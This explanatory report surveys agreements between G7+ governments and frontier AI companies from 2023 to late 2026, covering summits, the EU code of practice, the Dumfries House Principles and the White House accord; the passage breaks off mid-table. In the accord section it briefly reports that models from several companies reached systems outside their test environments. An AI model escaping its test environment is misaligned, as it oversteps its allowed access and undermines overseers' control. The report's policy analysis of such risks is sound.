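# Agreements between G7+ governments and leading AI companies on safe and beneficial AI deployment

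## Why governments and AI companies make agreements

Since 2023, governments have been making agreements with the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Most of these agreements are voluntary. A company might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, while a government might offer expertise, business or a chance to comment on future rules. Both sides want useful AI in hospitals, offices and public services soon, without the same systems helping criminals break into banks or acting in ways their makers did not intend.

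The governments belong to the Group of Seven (G7) or work closely with it. The G7 is a forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It cannot make law. Its leaders meet once a year under a rotating presidency and publish statements, which each government is then responsible for carrying out at home. Researchers at the University of Toronto, including Kirton, track whether governments do so. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that members' compliance was 74% for G7 commitments on AI and quantum technology and 91% for the digital commitments of 2025. These figures cover governments, not companies, and high compliance can reflect commitments that are easy to keep, such as promises to hold talks.

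Each presidency also invites partner countries. France held the presidency in 2026, and President Macron counted Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partners in what he called the G7+ (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). The G7+ has no fixed membership, and the United States may invite other countries when it takes over the presidency in 2027.

The agreements concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the field advances, so a commitment that names one model may be out of date within months. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the clearest examples. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside the company, with selected customers or with the public. A model used only internally can still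 do damage on the company's own network before anyone outside has heard of it. The companies' technical counterpart in government is usually an AI institute, a public body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### What each side has to offer

A frontier developer decides who may run its model, is the first to see what the model can do, and employs the people who trained it. A government usually learns of a new ability when the company reports it or releases the model. Kirton writes that no G7 leader is an expert on AI, and that the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find flaws in computer code, shocked all of them because it showed how vulnerable their military, government and private networks were.

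Governments can make laws, and a company may fear many different laws more than one strict law. Kirton argues that large technology firms do not want to comply with eight separate sets of rules across the G7, or fifty across the American states. If all the governments accept the same text, a company has some hope of working to a single standard.

Governments also have threat intelligence. In a declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers singled out two kinds of misuse, malicious cyber activity and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities (G7, 2026). States keep much of the important knowledge in these fields secret. A company can check whether its model answers a question about a weapon fluently, but it may need a government laboratory to find out whether the answer is right.

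Public money and public data matter more for adoption. Few private customers buy as much software as a state does, and no company could assemble the health, tax and court records that a state holds. The digital ministers wrote that governments can speed up adoption across their agencies with procurement guidelines for AI, and that private buyers could refer to the same guidelines. If private buyers do, safety conditions first written into public contracts will spread to private ones.

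Export control is the bluntest of these powers, and the US government holds most of it over frontier models. Bitter (2026) recounts in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that, days before the leaders met in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice.

The US government therefore bargains from a different position than France or Kenya. It deals with companies under its own jurisdiction. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.) Other governments in the G7+ mostly deal with a foreign supplier whose own government can stop the supply, and no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI removes that risk. They can offer access to their markets or threaten to buy elsewhere. Macron used this argument in June, saying that nobody would buy American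 AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). France would also put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

An agreement is quicker to write than a statute, and a company can promise a foreign government things that the government could not order it to do. The weaknesses are that the company chooses whether to promise anything, and that the government often depends on the company to learn whether it kept its promises.

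The official argument for these agreements is that safety and speed support each other. The digital ministers called secure and trustworthy AI "a foundation for accelerating innovation, trust, and adoption". They gave no evidence for this, but it is plausible over several years, since a bank or a hospital will hesitate to build on a system that might fail. The two aims still conflict whenever a company has to choose between testing for another month and releasing ahead of its rivals.

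### From safety pledges to plans for adoption

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary pledges to the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, protect the models from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Later agreements followed the same pattern, in which companies make public promises to a government and face no penalty for breaking them.

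Japan held the G7 presidency that year and started the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 governments drew up guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. These gave companies a common text, so they no longer had to guess what each government expected of them. Under the Italian and Canadian presidencies, the G7 then built a reporting framework in which developers publish their own accounts of how they follow the code. Nineteen organisations answered the first round in April 2025, and 31 had answered the revised version by October 2026 (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*).

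At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, meaning its own rules on which risks it measures and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. The commitments also added a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below that level.

The emphasis changed at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which gave adoption as much weight as safety. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, the European Commission president said that past summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety and that this one was "focused on action".

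Four months later, at Kananaskis in Canada, the leaders of the G7 (2025) issued a statement on AI for prosperity, which added governments and small firms as customers for AI. Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to find ways to overcome obstacles to using AI in public services, and the leaders set up a network of government AI experts to share what worked. They also published an AI adoption roadmap for small and medium-sized companies, covering computing power, skills and worked examples. The five-page statement does not mention frontier models or testing before release.

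By May 2026 the digital ministers had returned security to the top of the agenda, making secure AI the first of their four priorities. They also planned talks on how to compare methods of assessing risk, with the international network of AI institutes among the participants.

### The Evian summit of June 2026

The G7 leaders discussed AI at a working lunch on 17 June 2026, the last day of their summit in Evian-les-Bains, France. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) records that it lasted about 110 minutes. By Kirton's count, this was only the second time that G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with heads of companies. The first was with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, also under a French presidency.

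Macron said all the G7 and G7+ leaders took part. The Japanese ministry lists twelve companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Sarvam AI, Synthesia and Salesforce. Dario Amodei came for Anthropic, Sam Altman for OpenAI and Demis Hassabis for Google DeepMind. Meta sent its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Before the summit, Euronext carried a list of expected guests that also included Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are not on the ministry's list.

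Every G7 country had a company among the twelve that took part, and so did India, with Sarvam AI. Bitter interprets this as deliberate, a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. The list of companies is consistent with that interpretation, since several of them do not train frontier models. Synthesia makes AI video, and Salesforce sells business software.

Altman asked the leaders for more regulation. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them, according to Stargardter's report, and he called for an international forum to set testing standards. Von der Leyen compared AI with aviation. "We test planes before flying them," she said, according to Reuters, and she argued that giving Europeans safe use of the best models served both the EU and the United States. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan spoke about protecting finance, telecommunications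 and electricity from attack, and said that Japan hoped to host an AI summit. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, told the Associated Press afterwards that the lunch had covered a number of proposals and that he thought "the consensus was we need something."

News reports differed on whether the leaders' discussions produced a written statement. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) reported that the leaders explored common principles on access but did not agree on a joint declaration. Stargardter, writing for Reuters, described a joint statement in which the leaders would task finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing the effects of frontier models. At his closing press conference, Macron listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, none of which was on AI.

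The accounts are compatible. Reuters was describing the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which is about energy, trade and economic imbalances and has a single paragraph on frontier models. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies, while considering productivity and labour markets. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate", and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups. This is weaker than the Reuters summary, which said officials were to assess the effects. The paragraph places no duty on any company and does not mention testing before release or access to models. Egypt, Kenya and South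 Korea supported the statement, which does not list Brazil or India among its partners.

AI has a larger place in the leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) singles out this call as the summit's declaration on AI risks to children. In it, the G7 leaders, with the support of all five partners, urged chatbot providers to build in safe default settings for children, parental controls and age checks. One sentence in the call concerns data sharing, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models, for the purpose of evaluating the "impact on minors' safety". The leaders observed that science and policy benefit from such evaluations, but promised only to work with others to support them. Bitter leaves out the stated purpose and quotes the sentence as a unanimous agreement, which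 would be a considerable result if it applied to frontier models.

The leaders' G7 (2026) statement on geopolitical issues, another of the nine, covers Ukraine, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific and does not mention AI. The remaining six are about cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical materials, migrant smuggling and drug trafficking.

Macron claimed more than the texts contain. He told the press that the leaders had agreed to build, over the following months, a platform for democracies to set common standards for frontier models and share what they learn about security. He said ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. The growth statement contains nothing about this platform or about the "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, which Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes as a subject of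 the talks.

Bitter's view that Evian made up in substance for its smaller share of digital commitments is hard to reconcile with the documents. Of the two passages Bitter quotes, one is about children and the other asks officials to keep talking. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) concludes that France got as much as anyone could have expected, but well short of what the world needs. That judgement is about the whole summit, but it fits the AI session better than Bitter's does. The leaders alone adopted the nine statements, and the companies at the lunch were not party to any of them.

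The G7's digital ministers discussed frontier models again online on 20 October. The meeting produced a chair's statement, which reports the discussion but does not bind the participants. As 春夏冬 points out, the statement presents a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier models only as an option. The five partner countries joined the meeting to discuss its other subject, the protection of minors, so only the G7 members took part in the discussion of frontier models.

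Governments and companies issued a joint text on 9 November, which France published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Netherlands as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories cited Hiroshima, Seoul and Evian as groundwork and committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, has the first list of names. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, alongside the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Google DeepMind and Meta had been at the lunch in Evian but are not on the list. Canada and France are the only G7 countries listed. The United States,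 the one government with direct authority over most frontier developers, is absent.

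## Choosing the parties and the legal form

The absence of the United States from the Paris Call illustrates a problem that drafters face before they write any terms on testing or access. The choice of parties determines whose conduct the agreement can change, and the legal form determines whether a breach has consequences.

The simplest agreement is between one government and one company. Two legal teams can finish it in weeks, and it can cover a particular model, a secret threat or a single hospital system. But it does not bind the company's rivals. A company that accepts demanding tests alone loses time to its competitors, so it will press for mild terms. It can also sign first with whichever government asks for the least.

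Bringing several companies into one text removes some of that disadvantage. The US government is best placed to do this and has done it twice, with the pledges of 2023 and the White House accord of September 2026. However, the least willing company then has a large say in the wording. A government's involvement may also help with competition law, which in most countries limits agreements between rivals to hold back products. That could matter for OpenAI's proposal of 30 November that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

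A group of democracies can offer companies a single agreement that covers many markets, and can pool the expertise of several AI institutes. But each additional government adds another round of clearance, and the group cannot compel American companies if the United States does not join. The Paris Call has this form. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the call lacks means of enforcement.

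A worldwide body would close the most gaps but take the longest. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further through the Group of 20, a forum of large economies that includes China, Russia and the United States. Britain is about to take over the group's presidency, and Burnham hopes leaders will ratify a global AI agreement at the Manchester summit, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

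### The proposals made around Evian

At the closed Evian lunch, Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada supported the idea, by the same account, but nobody made a binding commitment. In Amodei's version, described in Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026), members would get structured access to frontier models, restrict trade in chips and components to exclude China, and work together on risks in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

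Amodei asked for American leadership five days after the American government had forced Anthropic's newest models offline. The request may still make sense, because the government can issue such orders with or without a coalition, and a coalition with written rules might at least make such orders more predictable.

Altman's forum would have a wider role, setting testing standards, analysing capabilities and risks impartially, and giving nations a place to cooperate. Two weeks later, in the *Financial Times*, he described the forum as US-led. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent experts would sit on the forum, which would hold back companies tempted to race unsafely.

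Altman named three models: aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China belongs to the main bodies in all three fields, and none of those bodies makes access conditional on American leadership. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can walk around an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where companies train frontier AI models.

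On 14 July, Hassabis published his own design for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, he modelled it on FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers and disciplines those who break them. FINRA works because federal law obliges almost every broker that deals with the public to join, and because a government commission supervises it. Without such a law, an AI standards body would depend on companies choosing to stay in.

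DPA reports that Macron wanted regulation to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes. His platform therefore resembles Amodei's coalition in its approach to China, but differs on who leads. Macron wanted several democracies to build the platform jointly, and he had just criticised the order against Anthropic as nationalist. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany was more conciliatory, saying Europe had to engage with Washington to keep the benefits of AI open to all countries.

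European companies had doubts about American standards too. In Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), Mensch of Mistral warned that an American company becomes "unassailable" abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them". Mistral competes with American companies, so Mensch has an interest in saying this, but the risk is real because whoever writes a test can write it around their own products and procedures. Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, nonetheless thought standards were the most realistic thing to agree on.

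Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. This would reduce the companies' control, but it would not settle how much control the United States should have, which is what worries Mensch.

### Whether to leave China out

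The case for exclusion rests partly on secrecy. Governments that test models for help with cyberattacks or pathogens learn things that would be useful to an attacker, and they will share less of it if a strategic rival is a party to the agreement. Exclusion also lets the United States and its allies keep using their control over much of the supply of advanced chips as a source of pressure. Amodei (2026) expresses a larger fear in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If democracies slow down under an agreement that does not bind China, they need some other way to stay ahead. Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with export controls on chips, a block on Chinese access to remote data centres, and better protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles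 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

An agreement that excludes China does not cover the models China builds. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that models from around the world, including open ones that anybody can download, will increasingly approach today's frontier. A dangerous Chinese model would harm people in Paris or Nairobi however strict the democracies' agreement was. China may also respond to exclusion by setting up a rival system. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* finds that China already aims to build an alternative structure for AI governance. Countries in neither camp could then choose between two sets of standards.

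Much of this disagreement goes away once drafters separate access from safety, as Amodei's plan from earlier in the autumn does. It would have the United States coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Such contacts need no treaty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each thought the restraint sensible and accepted it regardless of the other's conduct, and the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

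G7+ members should probably reserve models, chips and detailed test results for trusted members, and pursue a few narrow understandings with China separately. This arrangement is weaker than a common rulebook because a mutual declaration with China gives neither side a right to inspect anything and covers only restraints both already favour.

### Seven legal forms

A company cannot join a treaty, so an agreement between a government and a company is either a contract under some country's law or a statement of intent. A court decides which it is by asking whether the parties meant to be bound, and the title alone does not settle this. Drafters signal their intent by using "shall" for a duty and "intends to" for a non-binding aim. Many memoranda also explicitly rule out any legal obligation.

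| Instrument | Who signs | How fast | What it can demand | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | Leaders or ministers, sometimes with companies | Weeks or months, to meet a summit date | General aims and tasks for officials | Nobody |
| Multi-company pledge | Several companies, usually at a government's request | Weeks or months | What the least willing company accepts | Nobody directly; a consumer authority may act on a false public claim |
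| Memorandum of understanding | A government or ministry and one company | Weeks or months | Joint projects, talks, shared information | Usually nobody; either side can leave |
| Testing agreement | An AI institute and one developer | Months | Access to models and staff, with secrecy terms | Depends on the wording; secrecy terms are the likeliest to bind |
| Purchase contract | A public agency and a supplier | Months, or longer for a large tender | Conditions on the product or service bought | The agency, by withholding payment or going to court |
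| Code of practice backed by law | Companies, after experts or officials draft it | About nine months for the EU's, once the law existed | Detailed ways to meet duties in the law | The regulator, under the law |
| Statute | Nobody; a legislature passes it | Months to years | Anything the constitution allows, including a ban on release | Regulators and courts |

Statutes vary most in how long they take. The EU's AI Act took a little over three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force. California passed SB 53, its law on frontier developers, within a year, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

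Governments that cannot or will not legislate can do the most with a purchase contract, which is fully binding and can include audit rights or a duty to report faults. However, the contract covers only the product bought. A health ministry can set terms for the assistant its doctors use, but not for a more capable model that the supplier is training for itself. Governments can also combine legal forms. A memorandum can announce a testing agreement, and a contract can oblige a supplier to keep a public pledge that nobody could otherwise enforce.

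### The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most developed example of a voluntary text backed by a law. The AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, but many of these duties are broadly worded. Independent experts wrote the code to explain how a company can meet them, after consulting developers, academics, rightsholders and campaign groups. They started in September 2024 and missed the act's deadline of May 2025. The Commission published the code in July 2025, shortly before the duties began to apply.

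The code has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** A company fills in a standard form about each model, covering matters such as its size, training data and energy use. It keeps the form up to date, gives relevant parts to businesses that build on the model, and supplies more to the authorities on request.
- **Copyright.** A company adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Its web crawlers must respect machine-readable signals by which publishers refuse the use of their work, and must not get around paywalls. It also takes steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works, and gives rightsholders somewhere to complain.
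- **Safety and Security.** This chapter is for the few companies whose models pose what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies write a safety framework and assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, report to the Commission's AI Office on each model and notify it of serious incidents.

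More than twenty companies signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, objecting that the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright terms went too far. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

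These refusals did not free Meta and xAI from the legal duties that other companies have. They must show the Commission by other means that they meet those duties, while a signatory can point to the code. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, which should mean fewer requests for information, and that it might count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. Signing does not give a company immunity, and under the act only compliance with formal European standards creates a legal presumption that it is meeting its duties.

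Signing therefore gives a company convenience and predictability, and gives the regulator a common standard. This works because companies find refusing less comfortable than signing. Without a statute they face no such pressure, so a G7+ government that copied the three chapters into a memorandum would have the EU's wording but not its leverage over the companies. Even in Europe that leverage is incomplete, because the act chiefly concerns models that companies place on the EU market. A model that an American developer uses only in its own laboratory may fall outside it.

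### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III met heads of AI companies at the Dumfries House estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs, then held confidential talks and published ten principles at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December. Under these principles, AI should serve people and the environment and be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. Humans must stay in control because "the stakes are ultimate", and developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

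Reports disagree about whether the companies signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, citing the BBC, and adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind them. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), calls people from these companies and from Amazon "participants" who contributed to the text, and does not use the word "signatory". George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, is quoted as welcoming the principles, but not as committing to follow them.

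The foundation adds that the principles do not "prescribe a regulatory system" and are meant to help people judge their choices. On this evidence they have no legal force, whether or not anyone signed a copy, because they contain no duty precise enough for a court to apply and give nobody a stated right to complain. The King can bring people together but does not make government policy. The British government is not a party to the principles, although Burnham attended the reception and LaCasse's headline credits the UK with securing the pledges.

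The text could still carry some weight if others build on it. Burnham could draw on it for his G20 agreement, or a public buyer could ask suppliers how they apply it. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, described the work involved as deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system, and being able to step in when something goes wrong. Hassabis praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions of values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). That focus on values is a problem for a drafter who needs to know what a company will do next month.

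### Voluntary pledges or law

Speed is the strongest argument for pledges. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as its makers intend). No legislature could have arranged either step as quickly. Supporters of law reply that a company can drop such a measure as quickly as it adopted it, perhaps in the week a rival releases something better.

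Companies also know more about their models than legislators do, so laws written without their input can regulate the wrong thing. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* criticises the AI Act and parts of President Biden's executive order for thresholds based purely on computing power rather than actual risk. But it also calls exclusive self-regulation "somewhere between naïveté and hubris" and argues that Congress should act, with industry and civil society setting the standards. Companies' expertise is a much stronger reason to involve them in writing the rules than to let them decide whether the rules apply.

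The argument from adaptability is that good practice spreads by itself and can change as models do. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is believable, although the evidence for it is the account of Anthropic's own chief executive. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and care about. Amodei also admits that while the leading company has the most influence, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

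He no longer relies on it alone. Even if most companies behave safely, he writes, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. His proposed law would require risk assessments and mandatory testing by government or licensed outsiders, and would give evaluators roughly the access an employee has. It would also limit how far AI may improve itself without human involvement and how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Government could block a model's release, or even its training or internal use. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in September, when Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wants industry standards too, as a complement to law. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards.

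Both companies have something to gain. A rule that binds every competitor puts a careful company at less of a disadvantage than a promise it keeps alone, and one federal law would be simpler than many state ones. Lehane would apply the duties only to a few well-resourced laboratories, not to startups, which makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of trying to shut out small rivals. OpenAI has also backed laws in California, New York and Illinois, and now supports some California bills it had earlier declined to endorse.

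Opponents of a statute can point to how governments use power over models. Because of Anthropic's experience in June, Amodei wants any power to block a model to come with a defined procedure, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Opponents can also point out that a mistaken law is slow to repeal. The usual answer is the European arrangement, in which the statute sets the duty and the details are left to a code that experts can revise.

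Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, is another legal route. It can work even when regulators don't know the right precautions, because a company facing large claims has its own reasons to look for them. The EU is extending liability to software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat it as a product whose maker is responsible for defects. But courts act after the damage, and victims may struggle to prove which model caused it. In a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of paying them would deter too little. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate accidents, but a duty to test beforehand is better for the worst cases.

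An American statute is still uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

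Until Congress acts, governments will mostly rely on pledges, but a pledge can make later legislation easier. In Seoul in 2024, companies voluntarily promised safety frameworks. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow such a framework or face a civil penalty. Legislators could move quickly in part because the companies had already written their frameworks.

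## Writing safety promises that can be checked

A voluntary pledge can prepare the way for a law, or embarrass the company that breaks it, only if outsiders can tell whether the company kept it. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to check, because almost nothing a company did would clearly break it. A promise to give the UK AI Security Institute three weeks with each new model before release can be checked by comparing the date the institute got access with the release date.

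A checkable commitment has eight parts. The wording in this table is invented, for a promise about models that could help with hacking.

| Part | Vague wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "Industry" | The company and its subsidiaries, with one named executive responsible |
| What they do | "Address cyber risks" | Run the tests listed in an annex |
| To which models | "Advanced systems" | Every new model, including those that only staff use |
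| Above what threshold | "Where risks are serious" | Add safeguards to any model that breaks into the annex's test network |
| By what date | "In a timely manner" | Within 14 days of the first use by staff |
| With what evidence | "Appropriate documentation" | The test logs and a signed report |
| Shown to whom | "Relevant stakeholders" | The AI institute in full, the public in summary |
| With what result if missed | Nothing | No release until the institute has the report |

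One missing part can make the rest of a promise ineffective. If a promise sets a deadline but nobody outside the company receives the evidence, only the company knows whether it met the deadline. A threshold is useless if the company can choose which models to measure. Companies can easily measure computing power, but test results are a better guide to danger, as long as somebody builds the tests and keeps them up to date.

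Dates need a sensible starting point. "Before release" sounds strict, but a company may use a model internally for months before selling it.

Evidence can show effort or results. Payroll records can prove that a company hired ten security engineers, but not that its models became harder to steal. Negotiators tend to settle for promises of effort because they are easier to agree on and to check. A good clause includes both the step a company will take and some measure of whether it worked.

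### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed an agreement known as the White House accord. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. One of the document's two pages holds the signatures, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

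Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although both had made the 2023 pledges. No company from outside the United States signed either. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping and then drafted it. A company can write a well-informed draft, but it has little reason to include terms that would expose its own failures.

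The accord has four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also makes sure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
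3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The words about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. The layers resemble a structure banks have used for decades, in which business units manage their own risks, a separate team checks the units, auditors check both, and all three report to the board. But in banking, a regulator sets many of the standards and can ask to see the results.

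The accord is clear about who acts and fairly clear about what they do, but much weaker on the other parts of a checkable promise. Because it lists areas after the word "like", each company decides which further areas its controls cover. It sets no threshold, so if a company found that its model helps people make a pathogen, the accord would not oblige it to hold the model back. In Seoul in 2024, companies had at least promised to set such limits for themselves. The findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers provides for sending them to the government or the public. The September text also had no dates.

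Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but neither description changes its legal status. The signatories wrote only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

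In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the document as a voluntary path towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. This assessment is fair if the companies write the standards they promised to discuss. Without those standards, the four layers only check that each company follows rules it chose itself.

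### The task force and its deadlines

At the signing, Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he instead announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. The commission's involvement matters for a voluntary accord because the commission can act against companies that deceive the public about what they do.

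The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. It told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

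On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five promises from the White House's statement. Each appears here with what it leaves open.

| Date | What each company promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, powers and access |
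| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
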